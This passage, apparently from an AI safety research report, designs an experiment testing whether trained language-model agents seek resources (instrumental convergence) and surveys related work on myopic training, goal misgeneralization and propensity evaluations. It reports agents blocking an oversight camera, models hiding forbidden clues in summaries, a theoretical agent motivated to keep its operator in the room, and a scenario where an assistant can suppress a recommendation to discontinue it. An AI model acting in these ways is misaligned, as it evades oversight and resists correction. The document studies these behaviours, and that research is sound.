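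### Crediting one attempt with the success of the next

Ordinary reinforcement learning stops counting rewards at the end of an episode. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, extended the count to later episodes. Their method, LaMer, gives a language model up to *N* attempts at a task. After each failure the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read in the next attempt. The training signal for an action at step *t* of attempt *n* is a cross-episode return:

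$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

The first term is the reward from that step to the end of the current attempt. The sum adds the total reward of each later attempt, discounted by γ for every attempt in between. Ordinary training uses only the first term.

The discount factor γ determines whether an agent should use an attempt to explore. Suppose the agent has three attempts, a success earns 1 point, and the run stops at the first success. If it tries to win every time, with a 50% chance on each attempt, its expected return is 0.70 at γ = 0.6 and 0.83 at γ = 0.9. If it instead uses the whole first attempt to learn the level and then wins the second for certain, its return is 0.6 or 0.9, respectively. Exploring is better only when γ is above about 0.76.

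Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters, using three attempts and γ = 0.6 by default. They tested it on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on MineSweeper, and on Webshop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model solved when trained with LaMer and with the best of the four ordinary reinforcement learning methods they tried.

| Task | First attempt, ordinary | First attempt, LaMer | Within three attempts, ordinary | Within three attempts, LaMer |
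|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. We would expect this from an agent that gives up some early success for information, although an agent that just plays less decisively would also do worse at first. Intermediate discounts such as 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, while 0.9 helped in MineSweeper, where the agent has to uncover hidden cells.

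An experimenter could reuse this objective for the bridge builder but would need different settings. With three attempts and γ = 0.6, the machine that costs 1 unit would return only 0.19, so training would teach the agent to refuse it. Every attempt also starts from the same state, and only the model's memory carries over. As in the earlier example of replaying a game level with notes, the agent has a reason to explore but can't accumulate resources across attempts.

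### Chains of different tasks

In *Connect the Dots*, the model solves a sequence of different tasks in one environment. After each task it rewrites a short note, which the software adds to the prompt for the next one. Training credits each task episode with the average reward of that episode and all later ones in the chain:

$$R_j=\frac{1}{S-j}\sum_{\ell=j}^{S-1}r_\ell$$

Here S is the number of tasks, numbered from 0, and r is the reward for each. If the model fails the first task but solves the other three, the first episode gets 0.75 credit, whereas ordinary training would give it none. Writing the note earns almost no reward of its own, so nearly all its credit comes from later tasks.

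The main small-scale test was an altered version of the game Frozen Lake, in which a player crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. The model chose among four numbered directions, and each new environment shuffled which number meant up, down, left or right. Even the best player can't always avoid failure without notes. If three of the four squares around the starting position are holes, for example, the first move fails 75% of the time.

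Training raised the model's success on the first task of a chain from about 18% to 45%, and on the fourth task from 28% to 76%. The larger gain on the fourth task suggests that the model learned to record and use the meanings of the directions. The model also succeeded more often on later tasks in the longer test chains, which used larger maps.

Training on Frozen Lake also improved the model's results on simulated computer-terminal tasks, but this isn't evidence that the model carried useful information forward. It did no better on later tasks in a chain than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little to do with one another, so notes from one didn't help with the next.

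For the bridge builder, testing on longer chains than the agent trained on would not be enough. Building the machine in the first episode lowers that episode's credit by 0.1 in a chain of four but raises it by 0.05 in a chain of eight. An agent trained on chains of four would learn to refuse the machine, and might keep refusing it in a chain of eight, where building it increases its credit. That refusal would reflect the training horizon and provide little evidence about instrumental convergence.

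Longer training chains weaken the training signal for actions with only immediate effects. In a chain of 100 tasks, an action that gains 1 point in the first task and has no later effect receives only 0.01 more credit. *Connect the Dots* therefore suggests discounting later rewards or averaging over a limited window of episodes. Either could make training more stable, but a window of six episodes or fewer would also remove the reason to build the machine. Adding up all rewards and giving every episode in the chain the same credit isn't a good alternative, since it failed to train the model effectively on Frozen Lake in early experiments.

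If one action is best in most training situations, a model can raise its average reward by favouring that action everywhere. *Connect the Dots* proves this for a simple problem with two situations and two actions, where a sufficiently balanced mix leads the model to choose according to the situation. The experimenter should therefore include some chains that are long enough to make the machine worth building and others that are too short, because otherwise the agent may learn to build machines regardless of chain length.

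One of the larger experiments, with a 27-billion-parameter model, comes closer to a real investment. The model crosses a grid whose squares carry hidden penalties, and each route reveals the penalties of nearby squares. A detour can therefore lower the reward on the current task but give the model a better map for later ones. Before training, the model did worse on later tasks than on the first, apparently because it handled the partial map and its own notes badly. A long chain of tasks gives such an agent more information but doesn't help it plan.

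### Why attempts stop being comparable

Several of these methods train a model by comparing a group of attempts at the same task. They reinforce actions in attempts that score above the group's average and discourage actions in the rest. The comparison is fair as long as all the attempts start from the same situation, which a persistent environment guarantees only in the first episode.

For example, one bridge builder may store plenty of timber in episode 1 while another stores none. In episode 5, the first wastes half its timber and still completes two bridges, while the second uses its few planks perfectly and completes one. If training compares their scores in episode 5, it reinforces the first builder's waste.

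Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, encountered this problem while training models to keep notes on long conversations. Their system reads a conversation in sessions, extracts facts, and decides whether to add, change or delete entries in its memory. A separate model then uses that memory to answer questions, and most of the reward depends on the quality of its answers. Once two attempts have written different memories, either one's score in a later session may result from something it did much earlier.

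Their remedy combines two comparisons. The first still runs several attempts through the whole conversation and judges the final memory, but scores each session on the questions whose evidence came from it. The second picks some sessions at random, restores the memory one attempt had just before each, and reruns only that session several times. Since the reruns start from identical memories, differences between them come from that session.

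Adding the reruns raised a standard measure of answer accuracy from 46.6 to 49.7 out of 100 and reduced the share of necessary evidence missing from memory from 10.2% to 6.7%. Raising the maximum number of training sessions in stages, from 8 to 16 to 32, made a much larger difference. Without these stages, accuracy was 24.1 and the memory lacked 46.5% of the necessary evidence. Early mistakes in a long chain harm every later step, so a model may need basic skills before it can learn from a distant reward.

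The unequal starting points may mostly add noise. *Connect the Dots* has the same weakness, but it cites a standard result that the choice of baseline, here the group's average, doesn't change the expected direction of the updates. The choice does matter when the number of attempts is limited. In that case more attempts would help, though reruns might achieve the same with fewer.

The reruns also need a change before they can help train an agent to invest. Yan and colleagues judge each rerun immediately after the session, using questions about that session. In the workshop, this method would always count building the machine as a loss of 1 unit, and only the comparison across the whole chain would credit the later returns. To compare investments fairly, an experimenter would have to save the entire workshop, including the notes, and run every copy from that point to the end of the chain.

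LaMer, *Connect the Dots* and *Memory-R2* teach models to carry information forward. None of the three was designed to test whether agents gather resources, and nothing the models do leaves them with more materials, money or access later. The methods show that a training signal can cross the boundary between episodes, but it is still unknown whether the same signal would teach agents with different goals to stockpile timber.

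### Shortening the horizon on purpose

If agents seek power because it brings later rewards, designers can remove that incentive by making those rewards not count. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops this idea for a theoretical agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI).

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. BoMAI chooses actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, so by the time any of its messages can affect the outside world, that episode's rewards are final. BoMAI therefore couldn't increase its reward by gaining power outside, even if it knew how.

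This still leaves BoMAI with incentives to influence what happens inside the room. If the operator opens the door early, BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps, so it has an incentive to keep the operator there until the time limit. Cohen and colleagues also accept that it would try to give convincing answers, which may not be correct.

BoMAI must also learn how its rewards work, and it might wrongly conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. It could then persuade the operator to start something outside that later changes this number. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make BoMAI favour explanations of the world that need little memory during an episode. They assume that an accurate explanation would need more memory if it included effects of outside events on the current rewards.

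The safety proof depends on that assumption, and the evidence for it is modest. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. The proof also covers only the agent's eventual behavior, and a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still offers only informal arguments about how the agent behaves before then. BoMAI would also need an impossible amount of computing because it has to consider models of the entire world.

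BoMAI is consistent with Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which already excludes agents that don't care about later benefits. Cohen and colleagues present it as an exception to instrumental convergence, but it is more useful as an illustration of Bostrom's condition. The outside world persists and the agent learns from one episode to the next, yet it has no incentive to gain power outside because its goal ends with the episode.

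In MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, Farquhar and colleagues apply a similar idea to systems developers can build today. They reward each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. Training doesn't pass rewards from later steps back to the action. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. They prove that this training gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them.

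They show the effect of horizon most clearly in a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees it do so. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can push in both blocks and earn 2 points. Agents trained with a horizon of one step didn't learn to block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did. The researchers calculated the best policy for each horizon, so the difference can't be due to some agents planning badly.

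Blocking the camera is a small example of an agent disabling oversight to help it score later. This is evidence that the horizon can determine whether agents behave this way, but it isn't evidence of convergence, because the agents all had the same goal.

A short training horizon can fail to remove the incentive if the overseer's approval depends on real outcomes. In another experiment, a language model summarized each loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to put hidden clues to nationality in its summaries, while MONA did not. But the hidden clues reappeared when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the summaries, because the reward for the first step then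 depended on the later result again.

MONA also can't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step, and it doesn't remove goals the model already has. It may stop an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought developers probably didn't need MONA yet and recommended monitoring first.

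Training of this kind could provide a useful comparison in a persistent environment. The experimenter could train one group of bridge builders on the whole chain's reward and another on immediate reward alone, then give both the same opportunities to store timber. An overseer's approval would complicate the comparison. A sensible overseer would approve of storing timber that the agent will need, so agents in the short-horizon group might store it because doing so earned them approval.

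## How can instrumental behaviour be told apart from habit?

Training on the whole chain's reward gives the bridge builder a reason to store timber, but it also reinforces the act of storing. After this training, the agent might fill its store because it expects to need the timber, because filling the store has become a habit, or because it now values a full store for its own sake. All three produce the same behaviour in the training environment. Instrumental convergence predicts storing for later use, but an experiment that only counts timber measures the behaviour training rewarded, whatever its cause, so it can't test the thesis.

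### When a means becomes an end

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents like the key collectors described earlier, rewarding them only for opening chests. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although the delay lowered their discounted reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the corner of the screen where its collected keys were displayed.

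The agents could still find their way around test mazes they had never seen, so memorised movements can't explain why they collected keys. They seem instead to have learned a goal of having keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this goal was easier to learn than opening chests, because an agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests. Arike and colleagues call it "intrinsification" when an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent objective.

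Intrinsification may be just as dangerous as instrumental behaviour, since agents trained for many different ends might all come to value the same means. The two can still be told apart by what an agent does when the means stops being useful. An agent that gathers timber for its bridges will stop when timber no longer helps it build them, while an agent that values timber for itself will go on gathering it, even when this harms its original goal.

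More varied training reduces the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that collect apples and shields, which protect them from monsters. In longer tests, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had already encountered situations with no monsters left, and they behaved almost exactly like the 200-step group. Training in the workshop should therefore include episodes in which extra timber no longer helps, such as the last few episodes of each chain.

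A language model can also form a habit within a single run, without any change to its weights. Arike and colleagues tested what causes the drift that follows a temporary goal. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token of the same total length. When they instead replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, the drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. The pattern-matching explanation given earlier rests on these results, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Menon and colleagues gave newer models one goal for 15 steps, then the opposite goal for 10. GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models switched at once, but the results varied a lot between model families. An experimenter can guard against such habits by starting the test with an empty context, while leaving the stock and a short factual note in place.

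### Opportunities that never came up in training

The main remedy is to test the agent with a held-out opportunity, a chance to gain power that never occurred in training. Suppose the bridge builder has always worked with timber. In the test, it can buy a claim on a clay pit, and clay works as well as timber. Training never reinforced buying the claim, so a purchase can't simply repeat rewarded behaviour.

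This remedy can fail because an agent may not recognise a new kind of resource. An agent that ignores the clay pit may have no interest in power, or it may not have worked out that clay can be made into bricks. A more familiar opportunity is easier to recognise but provides weaker evidence. For example, an agent will easily recognise a new stack of timber but could take it from habit. A vote on who schedules deliveries is a very different kind of power, so an agent that seeks it is probably reasoning about its uses, but many agents will overlook it. It therefore makes sense to offer several opportunities that vary in how closely they resemble those in training.

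The experimenter can check whether the agent recognises which choice leads to more bridges by testing copies of it, which avoids giving the original any hints. The experimenter asks one copy which choice would lead to more bridges after ten episodes, and explicitly tells another to build as many bridges as possible over the chain. If the second copy buys the claim and the uninstructed agent doesn't, the uninstructed agent's refusal isn't due to a lack of ability.

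The experimenter controls only part of a pretrained model's training. Its pretraining data includes text about clay, bricks and people who got rich by owning land. An invented material with a made-up name and a plain description of its properties comes closer to a real held-out opportunity, though the training data still contains the general lesson that owning things is useful.

An agent that buys something entirely new could still be following a broad habit, such as "buy whatever can be stored", so the experimenter also needs conditions in which buying doesn't help.

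### A key that opens nothing

The useless-key study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used such conditions. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, crossed a small grid to a goal square one move at a time. It saw the whole grid as text, so it had nothing to remember or explore, and the experimenters could calculate the best route. They ran three versions about 100 times each.

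| Version | What the key does | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | Opens the door | Picked up the key in 100% of runs |
| The same task without the door | Nothing | Picked up the key in 17% of runs |
| Two equally short routes, one with a key on it | Nothing | Picked up the key in 67.3% of runs |

In the version without a door, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and about 97% of its moves were the best available. Of its wrong moves, 75% were towards the key. The key was therefore a weak distraction that made the agent take extra moves.

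The 67.3% figure is weaker evidence, though it sounds more dramatic. Collecting a key on an equally short route takes no extra steps, so an agent has little reason not to. The agent may also have favoured that side of the grid anyway. In a matching grid without the key, the agent reached the goal in 75.5% of runs, compared with 71.4% with the key. With about 100 runs in each, a four-point gap could easily be chance.

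Tests like this need baselines because agents also collect items by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far end got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the first agent's result is weak evidence that it had learned to want coins. The researchers thought the small difference could come from better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

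The grid study's design would have to change to work in a persistent world. A key without a door is useless in a single run, but in a chain of episodes a door might appear later, so an agent that carries the key could be planning ahead. The experimenter has to establish that the resource will stay useless for the whole chain, and that the agent knows this.

Behaviour that looks like habit can also come from a mistaken belief. The experimenters trained small classifiers to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from its network's activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The reconstructions were rough, and altering the network's activity changed the agent's moves only when the experimenters altered all layers at once. Still, the result is a good reason to check what an agent believes before attributing its behaviour to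 habit.

### Lessons from tests on animals and people

Psychologists have worked on the same problem for decades. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes their two standard tests. In outcome devaluation, an animal learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then eats its fill of one of them. If it acts for the sake of the outcome, it works less for that food afterwards, whereas an animal acting from habit keeps working for it. In contingency degradation, the food starts to arrive whether or not the animal presses the lever, and an animal that tracks the effect of its actions presses less.

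The experimenter must test for devaluation without giving rewards, or the animal could learn the new value by trial and error. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, researchers fed mice one of two flavours for 45 minutes, then counted lever presses that earned nothing. They tested each mouse after each flavour, so they could compare its two results. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour that pressing used to earn. The equivalent for a workshop agent is to freeze its weights and look at its first decision after the change.

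*Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an agent can adapt to a change in an outcome's value without planning if it has stored a prediction of where its actions usually lead, because it only has to attach new values to the old predictions. Changing what an action leads to is a harder test, since the stored predictions are then wrong. Making clay useless is a test of this kind because it changes what the agent can do with clay. It is also more practical than changing a trained goal.

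If an attempt to make a reward less valuable to an agent fails, the agent will keep working for it, which looks exactly like a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, studied 107 people who pressed keys for rewards. In earlier studies that used food, most participants kept pressing for a snack after eating plenty of it, but they might have wanted to take it home. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money and made one outcome a loss, far fewer people kept pressing for it. Those who did had often misunderstood the instructions. An experimenter should likewise check each agent's understanding separately, because a group that understands on average can include several agents that don't.

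People can also override a habit when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite studies in which participants acted from habit when they had to respond quickly, but not when they had longer to prepare. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that another standard test also missed habits. A reasoning model might likewise override a habit when it has room to think, so the experimenter should run the test both with and without letting the model reason before it acts.

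An agent's failure to adapt does not prove that its behaviour is a habit. Turner and Balleine (2023) argue in *Stimulus control of habits* that researchers must also show that a particular cue triggers the response. In the workshop, changing the wording can provide this evidence. If agents keep buying clay after being told it is useless, but stop when it has another name, the name was triggering the purchase.

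### The controls

Each control removes one reason to gather and leaves the rest of the workshop as it was.

| Control | What changes | What it means if agents gather just as much |
|---|---|---|
| Useless resource | Clay looks the same and costs the same, but nobody can build with it | They gather from habit, or value having clay |
| Resetting chain | The clay claim lapses at the end of the episode | They aren't gathering for later episodes |
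| Immediate reward | Training credits each action only with reward from the current episode | The training horizon isn't the cause |
| Harmful gathering | Digging clay damages what the agent wants | They gather whatever their goal is |
| Other wording | Clay gets an invented name, and the option moves to another place in the menu | Words and position aren't the cause |

To test gathering that harms the agent's own goal, the experimenter could train a caretaker whose goal is to keep the ground undisturbed. This is a stricter control than a useless resource, because an agent that buys useless clay loses only the purchase price, while a caretaker that buys clay defeats its own goal. But a caretaker that refuses clay may simply have learned to avoid digging, so a refusal is weaker evidence than a purchase.

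Levels in which rival explanations predict different behaviour can be ordinary. In the keys-and-chests maze, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* classes most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests as unable to separate the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests, because even an agent that values keys ends up opening chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours for keys. An oversupply of clay would work the same way, since a bridge builder can use only so much.

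### Measuring several influences at once

An agent's choice may depend on usefulness, wording and the amount of unrelated text in its context. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to estimate such influences separately. The study, done at the UK AI Security Institute, covered 23 language models in 11 written environments where a model could act against people's wishes. In one, an assistant sorted messages for a chief executive and could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant.

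The study varied 12 factors independently. Six were strategic, such as a conflict of goals, a threat of replacement, human oversight, and whether the forbidden action would work. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant material. The study used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an action. On this scale, the same four-point rise multiplies the odds by 5.2 when it is from 1% to 5%, but by only 1.2 when it is from 50% to 54%.

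Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the full set of factors could explain. Whether the action would work, the closest equivalent of the useless clay, had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences didn't strongly influence the models. However, they didn't know whether the models had understood that the action would fail. They often mentioned its futility in one sentence but spent paragraphs on threats and conflicts. In *Instrumental Choices*, by contrast, models almost stopped taking permitted shortcuts when the shortcuts no longer helped. The difference may be due to how clearly each study conveyed that the action was pointless.

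The workshop needs one more term than their equation contains. Clay should attract an agent only if it is useful and also lasts, so adding up a separate effect for each isn't enough. With U = 1 for useful clay and L = 1 for a claim that lasts, the log odds of buying are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=b+c_1U+c_2L+c_3UL$$

If agents buy clay for later use, c₃ should be large. A general liking for clay raises b, which leaves the other terms unchanged.

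Järviniemi and colleagues also faced the problem of circular analysis. Their first environments typically produced no forbidden actions, so they adjusted them until some appeared. Suppose an experimenter adjusts a scenario with a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Some of the drop would have happened anyway, because the experimenter had selected a version that happened to score high. To limit this, the team adjusted the environments using random combinations of factors and published their analysis plan beforehand. In the workshop, the experimenter should set the price of clay by piloting all the conditions with a few goals that don't appear in the main experiment.

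### A complete design

The main experiment varies whether resources are useful and whether chains persist or reset, which gives four worlds. An agent has a reason to invest only in the world where resources are useful and chains persist.

1. **Draw the goals.** The experimenter writes a long list of outcomes that an agent could bring about in the workshop and calculates how much clay would help with each. They draw 23 at random from those that clay helps by a similar amount. A footbridge and a road bridge shouldn't count as two goals.
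2. **Train the agents.** For each goal, three agents with different random seeds train in each world on the whole chain's reward. That makes 23 × 4 × 3 = 276 training runs. The agents handle timber, which is useful or useless and lasts or disappears according to their world. In worlds where timber is useless, a delivery in each episode provides enough material to work with.
3. **Check the agents.** Each one has to pass the earlier tests of its goal and its planning. The experimenter replaces failures at this stage, before seeing any results, and freezes the weights.
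4. **Offer the clay.** In a new chain of 20 episodes, each agent can buy a claim for 1 point. If clay is useful and the claim lasts, it pays like the earlier machine and gains the agent 2.8 points when bought in the first episode. The experimenter repeats the offer in many chains to measure how often each agent buys.
5. **Move the agents.** Copies of each agent then get the same offer in the other three worlds, after a notice of the new rules and some practice episodes.

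Each goal gets a single score, which measures how much more persistence increases purchases of useful clay than of useless clay. Suppose agents with one goal buy useful clay in 70% of persistent chains and 20% of reset chains, a difference of 50 percentage points. With useless clay, the rates are 25% and 15%, a difference of 10. The score is 50 − 10 = 40. A positive score counts in favour of convergence, and a score of zero or less counts against it.

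A positive score could still reflect a broad habit, because agents in the persistent world with useful timber have earned reward for storing things and the others haven't. The fifth step tests for this by moving agents between worlds. An agent that keeps buying after it moves to a world where clay is useless is acting from habit or values the clay itself. The best positive evidence comes from moving an agent out of a reset world, where it has never earned reward for saving anything. If it starts buying as soon as claims last, it has probably worked out the benefit. If it doesn't, the result means little, since its training never required it to plan beyond an episode.

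Changing the wording requires no further training. Agents trained on immediate reward and agents whose goals are harmed by clay require runs beyond the 276, but these groups can be smaller.

### Why 23 goals?

The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents with different goals, so the number of goals limits how strong the evidence can be. For example, 276 runs could come from only four goals with 69 runs each. If each goal were equally likely to score positive or negative, all four would score positive by chance one time in sixteen, no matter how many runs agreed.

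More runs per goal help only a little, because agents with the same goal tend to behave alike. If m agents share each of n goals and their results have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With 23 goals and a correlation of 0.8, three seeds are worth 27 independent agents, and ten seeds are worth 28. A few seeds are still useful for exposing unusual training runs and making each goal's score more reliable. Järviniemi and colleagues met a similar limit. They collected 628,653 samples, but they describe the small number of really different environments as a major bottleneck on the strength of their evidence.

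The analysis is a sign test. If usefulness and persistence make no difference, each score is positive with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. With 23 goals, the probability of 16 or more positive scores is then

$$\sum_{k=16}^{23}\binom{23}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{23}=\frac{390{,}656}{8{,}388{,}608}\approx 4.7\%$$

Fifteen or more would happen by chance 10.5% of the time, so 16 is the lowest threshold that keeps the risk of a false positive below 5%. The test is one-sided because the thesis predicts the direction of the preference.

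Statistical power is the probability that the experiment detects a preference that exists. If 75% of goals would produce a positive score, the probability that at least 16 out of 23 do so is 80.4%.

| Goals | Positive scores needed | False positives | Power at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 24.4% |
| 18 | 13 | 4.8% | 71.7% |
| 22 | 16 | 2.6% | 69.9% |
| 23 | 16 | 4.7% | 80.4% |
| 24 | 17 | 3.2% | 76.6% |
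| 30 | 20 | 4.9% | 89.4% |

Twenty-three is the smallest number that reaches 80%. Adding one more goal lowers the power, because the threshold also rises by one.

The 75% figure is a choice. It is below 100% because trained agents make mistakes and have other values, whereas perfect planners would buy the claim for every goal in the set. It also matches the share of reward functions that favoured the room in the earlier fork. Clark notes that, on Gallow's argument, random desires create only biases towards particular choices, so it would be unreasonable to require all 23 goals to agree. If the true share were 65%, the experiment would detect it only 41% of the time, so reliably detecting a preference that weak would require many more goals.

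### Reading the results

A result below the threshold isn't necessarily evidence against convergence. Fifteen positive scores would fall below it, but that result is 1.7 times as likely if the true share of positive scores is 75% as it is if the share is 50%. If the true share is 75%, thirteen or fewer would occur only 4.1% of the time, so a result in that range is evidence against a preference of that size.

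| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| 16 or more positive scores, and agents stop buying when clay becomes useless | Agents with different goals choose a new means because it helps them |
| 16 or more, but agents keep buying useless clay | Training produced a habit, or agents value the resource itself |
| Agents buy equally often in all four worlds | They like gathering, or respond to the wording |
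| Agents buy useful clay equally often whether or not the claim lasts | They misunderstood the reset, or expected a benefit in the current episode |
| Agents whose goals clay harms also buy it | Their goals aren't guiding the choice |
| Positive scores come mainly from one family of goals | The means appeals to agents with certain goals |
| 14 or 15 positive scores | Undecided: the experiment needs more goals |
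| 13 or fewer, and agents fail the recognition checks | The opportunity was too unfamiliar to test anything |
| 13 or fewer, and agents pass all the checks | Evidence against Goal Pursuit for these agents and this resource |

A split between families of goals would fit instrumental divergence, the term Alparslan and colleagues, citing Gallow, use when agents with different goals pursue different intermediate strategies. The experimenter should specify the families before the test, because it is easy to find a pattern among 23 goals afterwards.

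Even the most favourable result would support only Goal Pursuit, not the catastrophic version that Thorstad distinguishes from it, because it is sensible for an agent to give up 1 point to gain 2.8.

A clear null result would also not rule out instrumental convergence. Control of a clay pit is far less than the near-total control that Tarsney treats as the best case for convergence, and a commercial model might hold back because it was trained not to seek power. The experimenter could test the first explanation by offering control of the whole workshop, and the second by repeating part of the experiment with models that never had such training.

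## What would such an experiment cost?

Most of the cost comes from the text agents write while they train, so a first estimate multiplies five numbers:

$$\text{tokens}=\text{runs}\times\text{updates per run}\times\text{attempts per update}\times\text{episodes per chain}\times\text{tokens per episode}$$

An update is one adjustment of an agent's weights, and an attempt is one pass through a chain. The full design has 276 training runs. Suppose each run has 200 updates, each update compares 8 parallel attempts, and each attempt has ten episodes of 5,000 tokens:

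$$276\times200\times8\times10\times5{,}000\approx22\text{ billion tokens}$$

These numbers are assumptions, except for the 276, and the total is proportional to each. For instance, training on chains of 20 episodes would double the total.

### From tokens to money

NVIDIA's *Performance* page gives speeds for the whole reinforcement learning loop, including generating text and updating weights. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about 8 billion parameters, each H100 chip handled about 1,600 tokens per second. Processing 22 billion tokens would therefore take about 3,900 H100-hours, while the newer GB200 would need about 1,800 hours. Generating text alone can be much faster. In another NVIDIA benchmark, eight B300 chips running the same model produced 171,114 tokens per second, enough to generate all 22 billion in 36 hours. But agents in a workshop also have to wait for the workshop's replies and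 for their own updates.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, sells training by the token through its Tinker service. The company's *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3-8B at $0.60 per million tokens generated and $0.44 per million tokens trained on. At those prices, the experiment would cost about $23,000. The agent also has to reread the episode so far each time it acts. If it acts once every 500 tokens, it rereads 4.5 tokens for each one it writes. At the discounted price for text already stored, this adds $3,900. The total is about $27,000, or $97 per agent.

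Renting chips could be cheaper. At an assumed $3 per hour, 3,900 H100-hours cost about $11,600, roughly half of what Thinking Machines charges for generation and training. But a rented chip costs the same when it sits idle, so the saving disappears if the chips are busy only half the time. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) similarly puts the break-even point at 40% to 50% sustained use, though Huynh was writing for Beam, which rents out chips.

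The most expensive model on Thinking Machines' list is Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It can stand in for a frontier model here, since the leading closed models aren't on the list. The table also includes prices for million-token episodes. These assume that the agent clears its context every 32,000 tokens, which is about the most Qwen3-8B can hold on this service, and continues from short notes.

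| Model | Tokens per episode | Generation and training | Rereading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | $23,000 | $3,900 | $27,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 million | $4.6 million | $5.4 million | $10 million |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 5,000 | $1.26 million | $0.12 million | $1.4 million |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 1 million | $252 million | $167 million | $419 million |

Million-token episodes need 200 times as many generated tokens, but the bill for Qwen3-8B is about 370 times as large because the agent has more history to reread. If Kimi filled nearly all of its 256,000-token context before clearing it, rereading alone would cost about $1.3 billion. These totals exclude the text the workshop sends back to the agent.

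The assumption of 8 attempts per update is the most likely to be too low. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* trains models on long software tasks and uses 512 attempts per update, 32 at each of 16 tasks. At that number, even the cheapest row of the table would come to $1.7 million.

Chip-hours for very large models are harder to estimate. NVIDIA measured only 12.7 tokens per second on each H100 with DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At that speed, the 22 billion tokens would take about 480,000 hours. But an H100 that slow would bring in 36 cents an hour at Thinking Machines' prices for a later version of the same model, so the company must either run the model much faster or sell at a loss. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* also suggests that much higher speeds are possible, reporting updates in under five minutes on 28 H200 machines when training another large model, GLM-5, on software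 tasks. Each update used 256 attempts of up to 131,000 tokens. The whole experiment has 55,200 updates, and that many updates of this size would take about a million chip-hours, with eight chips per machine.

Published estimates for training on one hard task also vary widely. A post from Redwood Research gives a guess of $10 to $1,000 in compute, which a commenter thought was ten or a hundred times too low. The environment company Mechanize estimates about $2,400. At $97 per agent, the small version of the workshop is near the bottom of this range.

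The product also leaves out testing and failed agents. Offering each agent clay in 50 chains in each of the four worlds adds another 5.5 billion tokens, or about $4,300 with Qwen3-8B. If a quarter of agents fail the checks on their goals and planning, the experimenter has to train 368 agents to get 276 that pass. Pilot runs and the smaller control groups add to the cost as well.

These prices will soon be out of date. Huynh reports that Thinking Machines raised its price for generated tokens by about 50% in July 2026. Over longer periods, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out. An experimenter who needs a model that can plan 20 episodes ahead may therefore save more by waiting than by simplifying the design.

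### Episodes have to wait for each other

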